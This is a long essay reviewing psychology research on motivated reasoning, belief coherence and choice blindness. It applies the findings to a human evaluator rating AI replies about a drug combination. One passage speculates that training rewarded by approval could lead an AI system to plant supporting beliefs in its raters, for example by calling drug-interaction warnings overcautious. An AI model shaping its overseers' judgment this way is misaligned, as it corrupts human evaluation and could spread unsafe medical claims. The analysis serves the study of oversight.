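The 2012 paper reports a survey of 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk from climate change on a scale from 0 to 10. Kahan and colleagues tested the respondents' scientific knowledge with true-or-false questions and their numeracy with fourteen word problems, including the bat-and-ball problem. They grouped respondents by cultural outlook rather than by party. "Hierarchical individualists" favour established authority and dislike interference with business, while "egalitarian communitarians" hold the opposite views.

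The two groups' average ratings were far apart, at 3.15 and 7.4. Hierarchical individualists with more knowledge and skill were slightly less worried about climate change than the rest of their group (a correlation of −0.12), while more capable egalitarian communitarians were slightly more worried (0.08). If people dismissed climate change because they could not follow the science, the hierarchical individualists who could follow it should have been closer to the other group. The gap on nuclear power widened in the same way.

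Correlations of this size account for only about 1% of the differences within each group. They do count against the idea that a lack of scientific knowledge or skill explains the division, because the division should then narrow as knowledge and skill increase. They are much weaker evidence for Kahan's alternative, since people who know more science may also read more about the climate from sources they already trust. Kahan and colleagues call their interpretation provisional and ask for experiments to test it.

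### A test that flatters one side

Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, ran one such experiment with 1,750 American adults. They took the three-question CRT and then rated, on a six-point scale, how far they agreed that the test gave good evidence of how reflective and open-minded a person is. Before rating it, everyone read that psychologists believe it does. One group also read that people who accept climate change tend to score higher than sceptics, and another read that sceptics tend to score higher.

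| What participants read about the CRT | Average agreement, left-leaning | Average agreement, right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about climate views | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Climate sceptics score lower | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Climate sceptics score higher | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Both sides were more likely to call the test valid when the reported results favoured them, and to about the same degree. Kahan then compared people who had answered two CRT questions correctly with people who had answered none. Among those who read that sceptics score higher, the partisan gap in the probability of calling the test valid was 28 percentage points wider (±19) for the high scorers. Among those who read that sceptics score lower, it was 8 points wider (±11), a difference that could be due to chance.

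Reflective people were more partisan in one version of the experiment and not reliably so in the other. Kahan says this in the paper, but later summaries tend to omit it. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated system 2 reasoning*, a blog post on the paper, says only that the tendency was greatest among the highest scorers. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* goes further and cites the experiment as one that "caught" people using advanced reasoning to protect their identities. But Kahan did not observe anyone's reasoning; he inferred it from the rating each person gave.

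His explanation for this experiment involves little arguing. He expected careful readers to see more quickly what the finding implied about their own side, and so to be influenced by their loyalties when careless readers would miss the implication. Perhaps the claim that sceptics think less was familiar enough for anyone to see whom it insulted, while the opposite claim took a moment's thought. That guess would explain the difference in results between the two versions.

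This question is also an odd measure of bias, because Kahan says in the blog post that he doesn't believe the CRT measures open-mindedness at all. If he is right, the people who rejected the test because it made their opponents look good reached the correct answer for a bad reason.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

The experiment in *Motivated Numeracy*, which Kahan and his co-authors circulated in 2013 and published in 2017, avoids that problem because its question has a correct answer. The 1,111 American adults in the experiment first took a numeracy test scored from 0 to 9. Each then read about a fictional study and had to say what its results showed.

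For some participants, the study concerned a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Researchers compared cities that had passed a ban with cities that had not, and counted how many in each group saw crime rise or fall over the next year. Yu and Opfer (2024) used the same problem in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* and give the numbers.

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
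|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Participants saw only the four counts. To answer correctly, they had to work out something like the last column:

$$\frac{223}{223+75} = \frac{223}{298} \approx 74.8\% \qquad\qquad \frac{107}{107+21} = \frac{107}{128} \approx 83.6\%$$

In this version, crime rose in most cities of both kinds, but less often in those with a ban, so the ban was associated with less crime.

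Most people take one of two shortcuts, and Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both would give the wrong answer. One is to look only at the cities with a ban, where crime increased in 223 and decreased in 75, and conclude that bans make crime worse. The other is to compare only the cities where crime increased, 223 with a ban and 107 without, and reach the same conclusion, overlooking that more than twice as many cities had a ban as did not.

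In a second version, the researchers kept the four numbers where they were and swapped the headings "increased" and "decreased". The correct answer was now that the ban was associated with more crime, while the shortcuts suggested less. Two other versions used the same numbers for a cream that made skin rashes better or worse. Each person saw only one version, so the researchers could compare how people handled identical arithmetic when the answer pleased them, when it didn't, and when they had no reason to care.

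Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong, which is worse than chance. Numeracy helped a good deal with the skin cream version, where 75% of those who scored 7 or more on the numeracy test answered correctly. With the gun ban version, only 57% of people with such scores did.

The researchers then used a statistical model to compare liberal Democrats with conservative Republicans. They estimated the partisan gap, which is how much more likely people were to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their side than when it suited the other. The gap was 25 percentage points (±10) for people with a numeracy score of 3 and 45 points (±14) for people with a score of 7. Neither group showed a meaningful gap over the skin cream.

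This is the best-known evidence that better reasoners are more partisan, but the estimate is not very precise. The difference between the two gaps is 20 points, give or take 16, so the true figure could be as low as 4. Only about a tenth of the sample scored 7 or higher, so the two gun-ban versions together had perhaps 55 such people. Later attempts to repeat the result, including Yu and Opfer's, have had mixed success. Expectations as well as loyalties may have affected the answers. Participants with average politics did much better when the correct answer was that the ban had increased crime, and the researchers suspect that many people on both sides already doubted that a ban would work.

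How the gap widened matters more for the question of reflection than its exact size. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely highly numerate partisans were to answer correctly than less numerate partisans on the same side.

| | Correct answer suits their side | Correct answer suits the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

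None of these numbers is negative. Highly numerate partisans were further apart because they got more answers right when the correct answer supported their side. As far as these estimates can show, they didn't get more wrong when it supported the other side, although the less numerate did so badly in that case that there was little room to do worse.

The more able partisans were therefore both more accurate overall and more one-sided. Batailler and colleagues found something similar in the news studies. On this point, the data from the two research programmes disagree less than their titles imply.

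### Stopping early or building a defence

Kahan and colleagues explain the gun-ban result by what we can call selective effort, rather than by people thinking hard in order to stay wrong, which is what "motivated System 2 reasoning" suggests. A numerate Democrat looks at the table and uses a shortcut to get a quick answer. If the answer is that bans reduce crime, she is content and stops. If it is that bans increase crime, she looks again, works out the proportions and finds that the quick answer was wrong. A numerate Republican does the same with the answers reversed. Less numerate people may look again too, but they can't find the mistake.

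Even when the correct answer suited their politics, less numerate partisans did much worse than highly numerate ones. This supports the view that reasoning ability serves group identity, because the two groups would have done equally well if they had picked the answer they liked without looking at the numbers. People apparently needed the arithmetic to find the welcome answer when a shortcut pointed away from it.

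In selective effort, people make errors because they don't think further. The Democrat who wrongly concludes that the ban reduced crime has accepted an easy answer, as the lazy-thinking account says people do, rather than argued herself into it. Whether she thought further depended on her politics.

The name "motivated System 2 reasoning" more naturally describes rationalization, in which a person keeps thinking, sees where the evidence points, and builds a case against it. The students in Taber and Lodge's experiments seem to have done this when they filled their lists with objections. Kahan's writings include this idea too. The climate paper says that knowledge and skill make it easier to find and use evidence about a group's position, "or explain away" evidence against it. Kunda made much the same distinction in 1990, when she contrasted a theory in which goals determine when people stop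 reasoning with her own, in which goals can also determine which facts and rules they bring to mind.

Both habits begin with a closer look at whatever is unwelcome, and the result depends a lot on the material. Someone who carefully checks a table of four numbers has little to find except the right answer. In an argument about affirmative action, there is always something to object to. The reply about the two medicines is in between. It contains a definite error, but an evaluator who wanted to defend it could say that the mechanism is well known or that the doses are too low to matter.

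Selective effort is an inference, because Kahan and colleagues recorded only people's final answers, not their response times or working. A Democrat could have calculated both percentages, disliked the result, decided that cities with bans must have been more dangerous in the first place, and given the answer she preferred. This rationalization would produce the same recorded answer as stopping early.

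The two mechanisms imply opposite effects of compulsory further thought. If a numerate partisan went wrong because she stopped thinking too soon, making her work out both proportions should correct her, since the skin cream results show that she has the skill. If she went wrong by building a defence, more time would let her build a better one.

More time alone might not be enough even when the problem is selective effort. An evaluator who stopped because the answer satisfied her is still satisfied when her supervisor gives her another hour. He would do better to ask for the specific work she skipped, such as calculating the rate of increase in each group of cities. But he has to know what she skipped, and asking won't help if she can't do the calculation.

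Rationalization seems to call for a different kind of instruction. Kunda describes an experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston on people who judged research more harshly when it went against their views. Asking them to be objective and unbiased had no effect, but asking how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite removed the bias.

If Kunda is right that any preference about the outcome can serve as a directional goal, either mechanism can affect an evaluator even if she has no political side. She may, for example, want to have been right when she approved the reply about the medicines.

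## The view that reflection fits new claims to existing beliefs

If a Democrat has read for years that gun control reduces crime, she has an ordinary reason to look again at figures that seem to show a gun ban increased it. Kahan and colleagues think she looks harder out of loyalty to her side, but people also recheck surprising figures when no group has anything at stake. A man whose bathroom scale shows twenty kilos less than yesterday will step on it again, even if he wants to lose weight.

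The belief-coherence account starts from people's habit of checking new claims against what they already believe, a habit that requires no loyalty to a group. Yilmaz and Ståhl (2025), in *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, call this process "cold", in contrast to the "hot", motivated process Kahan describes.

Pennycook and Rand helped develop this account, which mostly amends their earlier view. They had already argued that most people know too little climate science to reach the right answer by thinking hard. The new idea is that people without this knowledge can only test a claim against what they already believe, even when they sincerely try to be accurate.

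### Party and prior belief overlap

Americans' politics predict their factual beliefs, but far from perfectly. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook cite a Pew survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans said that human activity contributes at least somewhat to global warming, while 8% of moderate Democrats said that it does not. A researcher who records only people's party will therefore sometimes attribute an effect of their factual beliefs to party loyalty.

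The usual experiments make this mistake easy. In a design that *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* calls outcome switching, all participants read about the same methods, but the experimenter changes the result to please one side or the other. Kahan used this design for both the gun ban and the Cognitive Reflection Test. But as Tappin, Pennycook and Rand explain in *Bayesian or biased?*, switching the result also changes whether it fits what participants already believed. A conservative who reads that climate sceptics do badly on a test of open-mindedness has read something unflattering that may also not match the sceptics she knows.

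Prior beliefs also affect how people judge nonpolitical arguments. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes research in which people rated arguments on psychological topics as less sound when the conclusions contradicted their beliefs.

In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tried to separate the influence of political identity from that of prior beliefs. They ran three studies with the usual design, but also measured participants' factual beliefs about the issue and adjusted for them statistically. In effect, they compared people who belonged to different parties but held the same factual beliefs. Political identity still affected how people reasoned, but the researchers found no evidence that this effect was larger among more sophisticated people. The effect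 of prior beliefs did grow with sophistication, fairly consistently.

*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* supports the same conclusion, though less directly. The researchers expected Republicans and Democrats to misread figures about the disease in opposite directions, but found the two groups equally accurate. Accuracy still varied a lot between scenarios that used the same numbers. The researchers suggest, after the fact, that the usual design confounds prior beliefs with political identity.

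### Beliefs after the evidence

Most of these experiments measure how good people think a piece of evidence is, not what they believe after seeing it, and a low rating doesn't always mean that their beliefs stayed the same. Tappin and colleagues point out that the heavy coffee drinkers in Kunda's experiment rated the research on caffeine poorly but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk of disease.

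*Bayesian or biased?* showed 501 Mechanical Turk workers 16 political statements, such as the claim that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump. Each worker gave the probability that a statement was true and then saw a signal, either TRUE or FALSE, which they knew to be correct two times in three. Later they gave a second probability for each statement.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the second answer of an unbiased person. Someone who starts at 60% and sees TRUE should end at 75%:

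$$\frac{0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.75$$

People with higher CRT scores ended closer to this benchmark. The link was small, with a rank correlation of −0.20 between scores and average distance from the benchmark. The correlation was −0.18 in a second study of 1,004 people, who had to judge for themselves how accurate the signals were. The link was weaker in both studies when the researchers measured distance as a ratio.

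Compared with low scorers, high scorers responded more to signals that favoured their party than to signals that did not. In the first study, low scorers moved too far on unwelcome signals and not far enough on welcome ones, and high scorers were nearer to the right amount on both. The result looked at first like support for Kahan, and without the benchmark a researcher could easily have reported this correction as a bias.

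These studies are a mild test of partisanship. Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that none of their statements concerned a dispute as entrenched as gun control. Even a clever partisan also has very little to argue against in a one-word signal of known accuracy.

### Deliberating about the climate

To test the effect of deliberation itself, Bago, Rand and Pennycook varied it in experiments on climate arguments, a subject Kahan had studied extensively. They recruited 1,007 Americans through Lucid for one study and 1,266 for another.

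Each participant read six arguments from a debating website, three supporting the scientific consensus and three against it. One of the arguments against it was that the climate has always warmed and cooled, and that the twentieth century's temperature rise is within the natural range of the past 3,000 years. No argument mentioned a political party or a politician. Participants rated their agreement with each argument from 0 to 100.

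Some participants had to answer within 28 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots. Others read the same arguments with no deadline and nothing to remember. The hurried group then answered again without time pressure, as in the two-response design, but the main comparison is between their hurried answers and the other group's answers. This avoids the problem that a first answer can anchor the second.

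The researchers also asked participants which party they preferred and whether they thought human activity changes the climate. In the first study these questions came last, so the arguments could have influenced the answers. In the second they came first, with an added question about how serious the risk is. Party and belief correlated at 0.34 in the first study and 0.44 in the second. Most members of both parties accepted human-caused climate change. About 15% of participants did not, and the paper calls them deniers and the rest believers.

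If deliberation serves party loyalty, it should make Republicans agree more with contrarian arguments and Democrats agree less, even among people with the same beliefs about the climate. If it serves coherence with existing beliefs, it should make climate deniers agree more and believers agree less, whatever their party. The table shows the difference, in points, between unhurried and hurried agreement with the contrarian arguments.

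| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All believers | −8.1 | −8.5 |
| All deniers | +13.2 | +10.1 |
| Republican believers | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| Republican deniers | +14.3 | +13.8 |

Deliberation moved Republicans in opposite directions depending on what they already believed about the climate. Party loyalty can't easily explain this difference, since they all shared the same party.

The full statistical model shows the same pattern. It estimates how much deliberation changed agreement with contrarian arguments relative to other arguments. Going from the middle of the belief scale to firm acceptance of climate change made that effect 16 points more negative in the first study and 14 in the second. Going from the middle of the party scale to strongly Republican changed it by +1 and −1. The reported p-values imply margins of error of roughly 7 and 9 points around the party estimates, so the studies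 rule out a party effect as large as the belief effect, but they don't rule out a party effect of half that size.

An earlier version of *Reasoning about climate change* reports that deliberation improved how well people distinguished sound arguments from contrarian ones, on average by between 5 and 6 points. But believers outnumbered deniers by more than five to one, and deliberation pushed each group further toward its own view. In a sample made up mostly of deniers, the same process would presumably have lowered average accuracy.

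Deliberation did not reliably change how much believers or deniers agreed with the arguments supporting the consensus, which none of the accounts predicted. The researchers suspected that people had heard these arguments before and did not need time to see how they fitted with their beliefs. They asked another 4,733 people to rate how familiar each argument was, from 0 to 100. The supporting arguments averaged 53 and the contrarian ones 42. The less familiar an argument was, the more deliberation strengthened the influence of prior belief on how people judged it (a correlation of −0.64 across arguments).

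The 28-second limit may also have kept many hurried participants from finishing the argument, since people in a pre-test took about 27 seconds just to read one. They would have had trouble applying their beliefs to an argument they had only half read. Part of the effect attributed to deliberation may therefore come from reading to the end, and this too would matter most for unfamiliar arguments. The evaluator with the two medicines read the whole reply the first time, so she may have already done much to bring her judgment into line with her beliefs. An extra hour may add less to this than one would expect from these figures.

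### How an unbiased person could reach the same result

Deniers who thought longer came to agree more with bad arguments, but they may not have reasoned badly. The earlier version of the paper gives the example of a four-year-old whose parents and grandparents have repeatedly told him that Santa Claus is real. When another child says otherwise, he reasons sensibly in trusting the adults, even though his conclusion is wrong.

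Bayes' rule shows how this works. Suppose a source denies some claim, X. There is a 70% chance that the source is reliable, in which case it denies X only if X is false. If it is unreliable, it denies X half the time, whatever the truth. The probability of hearing a denial is then

$$P(\text{denial} \mid X \text{ true}) = 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$$

$$P(\text{denial} \mid X \text{ false}) = 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$$

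Anna gave X a 90% chance of being true before she heard the denial. For her,

$$P(X \mid \text{denial}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.15}{0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 0.85} = \frac{0.135}{0.22} \approx 61\%$$

$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{denial}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.22} \approx 32\%$$

Ben gave X only 10%. The same calculation gives him very different results.

| | Belief in X, before | Belief in X, after | Trust in the source, before | Trust in the source, after |
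|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 61% | 70% | 32% |
| Ben | 10% | 2% | 70% | 81% |

Anna and Ben heard the same denial from a source they trusted equally, and now Ben trusts that source far more than Anna does. Yet neither gave the denial special treatment, since both multiplied their odds on X by the same factor, 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. Anna's odds fell from 9:1 to about 1.6:1, and Ben's fell from 1:9 to 1:51.

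If an experimenter asked unbiased people with different prior beliefs only how good a source was, we should expect their answers to split in a way that looks like biased reasoning. Kahan's test-validity experiment asked a question of this kind, and so did Taber and Lodge when they had students rate the strength of arguments. A split in such ratings therefore can't by itself show that anyone was protecting a group.

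The effect grows with each disagreement. Suppose the source next denies an unrelated claim that Anna also thinks 90% likely. Because she now gives the source only a 32% chance of being reliable, her belief in the new claim falls only to 82%, and her trust in the source falls to 9%. After two disagreements she gives the source very little weight, though she followed the rule at every step. This happens even if both her beliefs were false and the source was right both times.

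People seem to reason roughly this way. In experiments reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants who received claims from partly reliable sources revised their views of both the claim and the source. The clearest effect was that they rated a source as more reliable when it said something they expected. They also became less confident in a claim when an unreliable source made it, as if such a source were more likely to be wrong than right. Someone who treats a distrusted critic this way could become more confident in their original view after a disagreement.

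### Whether identity came first

Kahan (2016) gives a good reply in defense of the identity view in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*. He accepts, with a worked example, that people who start from different beliefs can move apart without bias. But he argues that group identity can cause both a person's prior belief and the weight they give to new evidence. Prior belief will then predict how people treat evidence without being the reason for it, a pattern he calls spurious confirmation bias.

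Suppose Kahan's refinery worker became a climate sceptic ten years ago because his friends were sceptics. A researcher who adjusts for his scepticism today will find that his politics add little to the explanation of how he judges new claims, although they led to his scepticism. Adjusting for prior belief removes any influence that identity has had through that belief.

*Reasoning about climate change* concedes this. Its earlier version adds that Republicans may differ in what they think their party requires of them. If only the deniers regard denial as part of being a Republican, splitting Republicans by belief also splits them by identity, and the table above could still fit Kahan's theory.

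People might also defend a belief simply because it is theirs. The researchers think this less likely because deliberation strengthened the effect of belief most for unfamiliar arguments, whereas people should have the most to defend when their views are long established. This is only weak evidence, since someone who has met an argument many times may have a rebuttal ready and need no extra time to produce it. The researchers prefer to explain the effect by honest reasoning because that explanation is simpler and also covers logic puzzles, where no one has an identity to protect, but they say their data cannot distinguish honest reasoning from rationalization.

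Kahan has more direct evidence that values affect how people weigh evidence. In one experiment, people with pro-market views found evidence of global warming more convincing after they read about geoengineering, a technological fix that might make limits on emissions unnecessary. People with anti-market views who read about geoengineering found the evidence less convincing than those who had instead read about the need for stricter limits. The reading changed what the evidence implied for each side's values, but it did not obviously change what anyone believed about the temperature record.

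This is hard for a pure belief-coherence account to explain, but there is a possible answer. A pro-market reader may suspect that scientists exaggerate warming to justify regulation, and so trust them more when the proposed remedy is not regulation. That would be an inference about the source. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* reports two studies in which political sources were more persuasive when their claims went against their own leaning, as a Bayesian model of how people judge sources predicted.

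Kahan also cites experiments on nanotechnology, in which people who read about the subject divided according to their general outlook. Most had no earlier opinion of nanotechnology to protect, but they probably had beliefs about industry, regulators and new technology. As Kahan describes them, these experiments, like the one on geoengineering, show that values affect judgment but do not test whether more deliberation increases the effect.

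To separate the accounts, an experimenter would have to assign beliefs and party stakes at random, then vary how much participants deliberate. She could invent a food additive. Half the participants would read background facts suggesting that it is safe, and the other half would read facts suggesting that it is harmful. A separate coin toss would decide whether each participant learns that their party supports the additive or opposes it. Everyone would then judge the same new argument about the additive, some under time pressure and mental load.

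Deliberation serves coherence if it strengthens the effect of the background facts, and identity if it strengthens the effect of the party's position among people who read the same facts. It could do both. The experimenter would also need to stop participants from treating the party's position as evidence, perhaps by explaining that the party chose it in a vote trade before anyone had studied the additive.

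### Isolated errors and errors with planted support

The supervisor in the medicine case doesn't need to wait for that experiment. People's existing beliefs affect the conclusions they reach through deliberation, whether they compare new claims with those beliefs to be accurate or to feel loyal. This suggests that reflection should tend to remove an isolated error, which conflicts with the person's other beliefs, but preserve an error whose supporting beliefs someone planted beforehand. That is an inference from the studies, since the researchers measured the beliefs people already had and did not plant any.

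Suppose the reply says that the two medicines are safe together because the liver clears them by separate routes, when they actually share one. If the evaluator learned about the shared route years ago but did not think of it while reading, the error is isolated. During her hour she may remember it, notice the contradiction and withdraw her approval.

But suppose she has spent the past few months rating answers from the same system. Several of them mentioned the separate routes in passing, as an established fact. Others described published lists of drug interactions as overcautious. When she now checks the reply against what she remembers, she finds beliefs that support it. If a colleague shows her a list that warns against the combination, she is in Anna's position. Her confidence in the reply should drop somewhat, but she will also trust the list less, and the remarks about overcaution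 have already given her a reason to.

Training that rewards approval could favour answers that agree with what earlier answers taught the evaluators, because such answers seem more plausible to them. This requires no plan, and it could happen even if the evaluators are careful and have no side to defend.

Of the people in these studies, the climate deniers come closest to those whose supporting beliefs were planted. *Reasoning about climate change* suggests that they may be reasoning in good faith from corrupted beliefs, and puts much of the blame on those who produce and spread misinformation. But they were a small group, and no one knows how each of them formed their views.

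Other work by the same researchers fits this view less well. In *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2022) found that deliberation made people more accurate about little-known conspiracy theories only if they started with a strong leaning for or against conspiracies. If people fit new claims to their outlook, those who favour conspiracies should have become less accurate. Perhaps a general taste for conspiracies gives people few specific beliefs that support a theory they have never heard of, so believing the theory is still an isolated error. That would not explain why people with middling views failed to improve.

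If the distinction is right, the supervisor could use the hour better by having the evaluator look up how the body clears each medicine, in a source independent of the system, before she rereads the reply. That would help most if she did not yet believe that the body clears them by separate routes. If months of earlier answers have already convinced her, a single conflicting source may mainly make her trust that source less, and she would need several independent sources to change her mind.

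## The view that giving reasons can fix a planted judgment in place

Suppose the supervisor tells the evaluator to spend her hour writing a note on why she approved the reply about the two medicines. She will easily fill a page. On the fourth view, how she uses the hour matters more than how long she thinks. The reasons she writes down may have little to do with what led her to approve, and writing them may leave her surer than before.

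People readily give reasons for choices that had other causes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recalls an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson had people compare four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. No one mentioned position, and people explained their choice by citing differences that did not exist. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means making up an explanation without knowing it. Jonathan Haidt later argued that people make most moral judgments this way, reacting quickly and automatically and then reasoning to justify the reaction.

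People who make up an explanation for a planted judgment may come to believe it because they hear themselves argue for it. The judgment then has support that nobody had to plant. Unlike the rationalization that Kunda describes, this does not require the person to want a particular conclusion, only to think that the judgment is their own.

### Reasoning as a tool for argument

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber suggest why people would reason this way in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011). They argue that reasoning evolved for arguing with others, and that people use it to find persuasive arguments and to judge other people's. Persuaders need reasons for their own side, so people mostly find those when they think alone. They also settle for weak reasons, because in conversation they can look for better ones if a listener objects. Listeners are more demanding because they stand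 to lose if someone misleads them.

In a dispute, each side therefore looks for faults that the other has overlooked. Someone thinking alone has no opponent to do this and may just find more reasons for a first impression. Mercier and Sperber point to a logic puzzle with four cards showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on the back. Many choose E and 4, but the answer is E and 7. Only about one person in ten solves the puzzle alone, while most small groups solve it after discussing it.

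In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues compared how people make arguments with how they judge them. Participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then judged arguments that supposedly came from other participants, though one was their own. More than half of those who didn't recognise their own argument rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong.

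The supervisor could use this by asking a colleague to argue against the reply. This advice doesn't depend on the evolutionary part of the theory, which is hard to test. But how well it works depends on how much the colleague knows, since two people who know no pharmacology could argue about the medicines at length without finding a mistake.

### Changing people's answers behind their backs

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues introduced the trick of giving people a false version of their own choice. They showed participants pairs of photographed faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. They then handed participants the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected one. Participants objected at the time in only 13% of those trials. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

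*Choice blindness in financial decision making*, a later study, notes that participants in the original study gave much the same kinds of reasons for choices they had not made as for choices they had. Some mentioned details that appeared only in the face they had rejected.

This is the most direct test available of what reflection does to a manipulated judgment. The experimenter chooses the false answer without regard to its merit, knows what the person thought before, and can be sure that the reasons the person gives did not produce their original choice.

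The method also works on opinions that people care about. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes a trick survey that reversed people's answers on moral principles and current controversies. In that study, 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a study that moved people's answers into the opposing political camp during a Swedish election campaign. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes.

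Motivated System 2 reasoning does not easily explain the election result, because a left-wing voter who argues for a right-wing answer is not defending their side. The belief-coherence account does not easily explain it either, since the voter's other beliefs should have counted against the answer.

Wu ran the version closest to the evaluator's work. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI replies and chose the better one. In a fifth of the trials, Wu then presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and asked them why they had chosen it. Participants detected 9% of these swaps. One participant had chosen a reply that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the "morning star". After the swap, the participant praised the other reply, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

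### What giving reasons adds

These experiments show that people will defend a planted answer, but not that defending it changes what they think. Testing that requires comparing participants who give reasons with participants who don't. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that made this comparison at Lund University in Sweden, with 140 and 232 participants.

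Each participant rated 12 political proposals on a tablet, from complete disagreement (0) to complete agreement (100), and marked how certain they were. One proposal was to put elementary schools back under national control. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of the four across the midpoint, so that a supporter appeared to be an opponent, or the reverse. Participants could press a button to change any answer that looked wrong.

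Half of the participants only had to read each proposal aloud and say where their mark stood and what it meant. The others also had to explain why they held that view, while the experimenter avoided commenting. A few minutes later, everyone rated the same proposals on paper, mixed in with new ones. They did so again about a week later, and the researchers told them about the trick only after that.

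People corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own. The table combines both experiments and shows how many points, on a 100-point scale, people's later ratings had moved towards the altered answer. The tablet had moved the answers by about 50 points on average.

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, no reasons | 20 | 10 |
| Accepted, gave reasons | 30 | 20 |
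| Corrected, no reasons | 3 | 2 |
| Corrected, gave reasons | 4 | 2 |

Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who had argued for it shifted 1.5 times as far in the short run as those who had not, and about twice as far after a week. Many of the changes were more than small adjustments. A week later, 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second had crossed the midpoint of the scale from the original rating, compared with 12% and 17% of the answers that the tablet had left alone.

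This is good evidence that a planted answer can last, but weaker evidence that giving reasons fixes it in place. People who had to give reasons also corrected more of the altered answers, 53% against 44% in the first experiment and 56% against 46% in the second. Neither difference was statistically reliable on its own, but both were about ten points. Perhaps some people discovered that the answer was wrong when they tried to defend it. Those who still accepted it after trying may have been more changeable to begin with, which would explain some of their larger shift.

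Comparing all the altered answers, corrected or not, avoids this problem. Using the rounded figures in the table, people who gave no reasons accepted about 55% of the alterations and so moved about 12 points on average in the short run:

$$0.55 \times 20 + 0.45 \times 3 \approx 12$$

People who gave reasons accepted about 45% and moved about 16:

$$0.45 \times 30 + 0.55 \times 4 \approx 16$$

The difference of roughly four points is small. Strandberg and colleagues estimated it at 3.0 and 3.4 points in the two experiments, and neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. This comparison is the relevant one for a supervisor deciding whether to ask every evaluator for reasons. It suggests that asking would lead some evaluators to catch the error and make others more attached to it, with little change on average.

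In the second experiment, people spent an average of 93 seconds giving their reasons. Among those who accepted the altered answer, people who talked longer did not shift more. This fits the idea that the kind of thinking matters more than the amount, although the times ranged only from about half a minute to four minutes. Among those who eventually corrected the answer, people who spent longer on it did shift further towards it. The researchers noticed informally that these participants often began to argue for the altered position before they backtracked.

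More reflective people were more likely to correct an altered answer. Each additional correct answer on the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) raised the odds of a correction by about half. Strandberg and colleagues don't know whether high scorers remembered their answers better or had more worked-out beliefs. Among people who accepted an altered answer, however, they found no reliable link between CRT score and how far people's views shifted.

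This can happen to sensible people. Strandberg and colleagues think people work out their views partly by observing what they have said, and that a mark on a scale that appears to be their own is reasonable evidence of what they think. Arguments they have just given for the same view add to that evidence.

The accepted answers also moved about ten points back during the week. The researchers suggest that people's other attitudes, their friends or their usual news may have pulled the answers back, or that the memory of the false answer faded. The belief-coherence account would predict a pull from other attitudes, and such a pull would mean that isolated planted opinions tend to wear off. But a week was the longest interval they tested, and no one reminded participants of their new position or gave them further arguments for it.

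Memory can change along with opinion. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people answered a questionnaire, some of their answers were altered, and they later had to recall what they had originally said. When they had accepted an altered answer as their own, 68% of the time they remembered their original answer as closer to the altered one than it had been. They misremembered 19% of their unaltered answers. An evaluator whose judgment had been altered this way could not rely on recalling her first impression to correct herself, because she would often remember it wrongly.

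Effects on larger decisions are less certain. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false answers made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily". *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in how people in Argentina intended to vote, contrary to the earlier results from Sweden.

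### People who notice and say nothing

All these detection rates depend on people speaking up. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) examined whether people who stay silent have missed the swap. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer swapped eight of each person's choices. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When they saw all the pairs again afterwards, they identified 83% of the swaps they had not objected to and made few false identifications.

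Ten of these participants had never objected. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. People's pupils, which widen with surprise, also responded more to swapped pictures, even when the person did not object.

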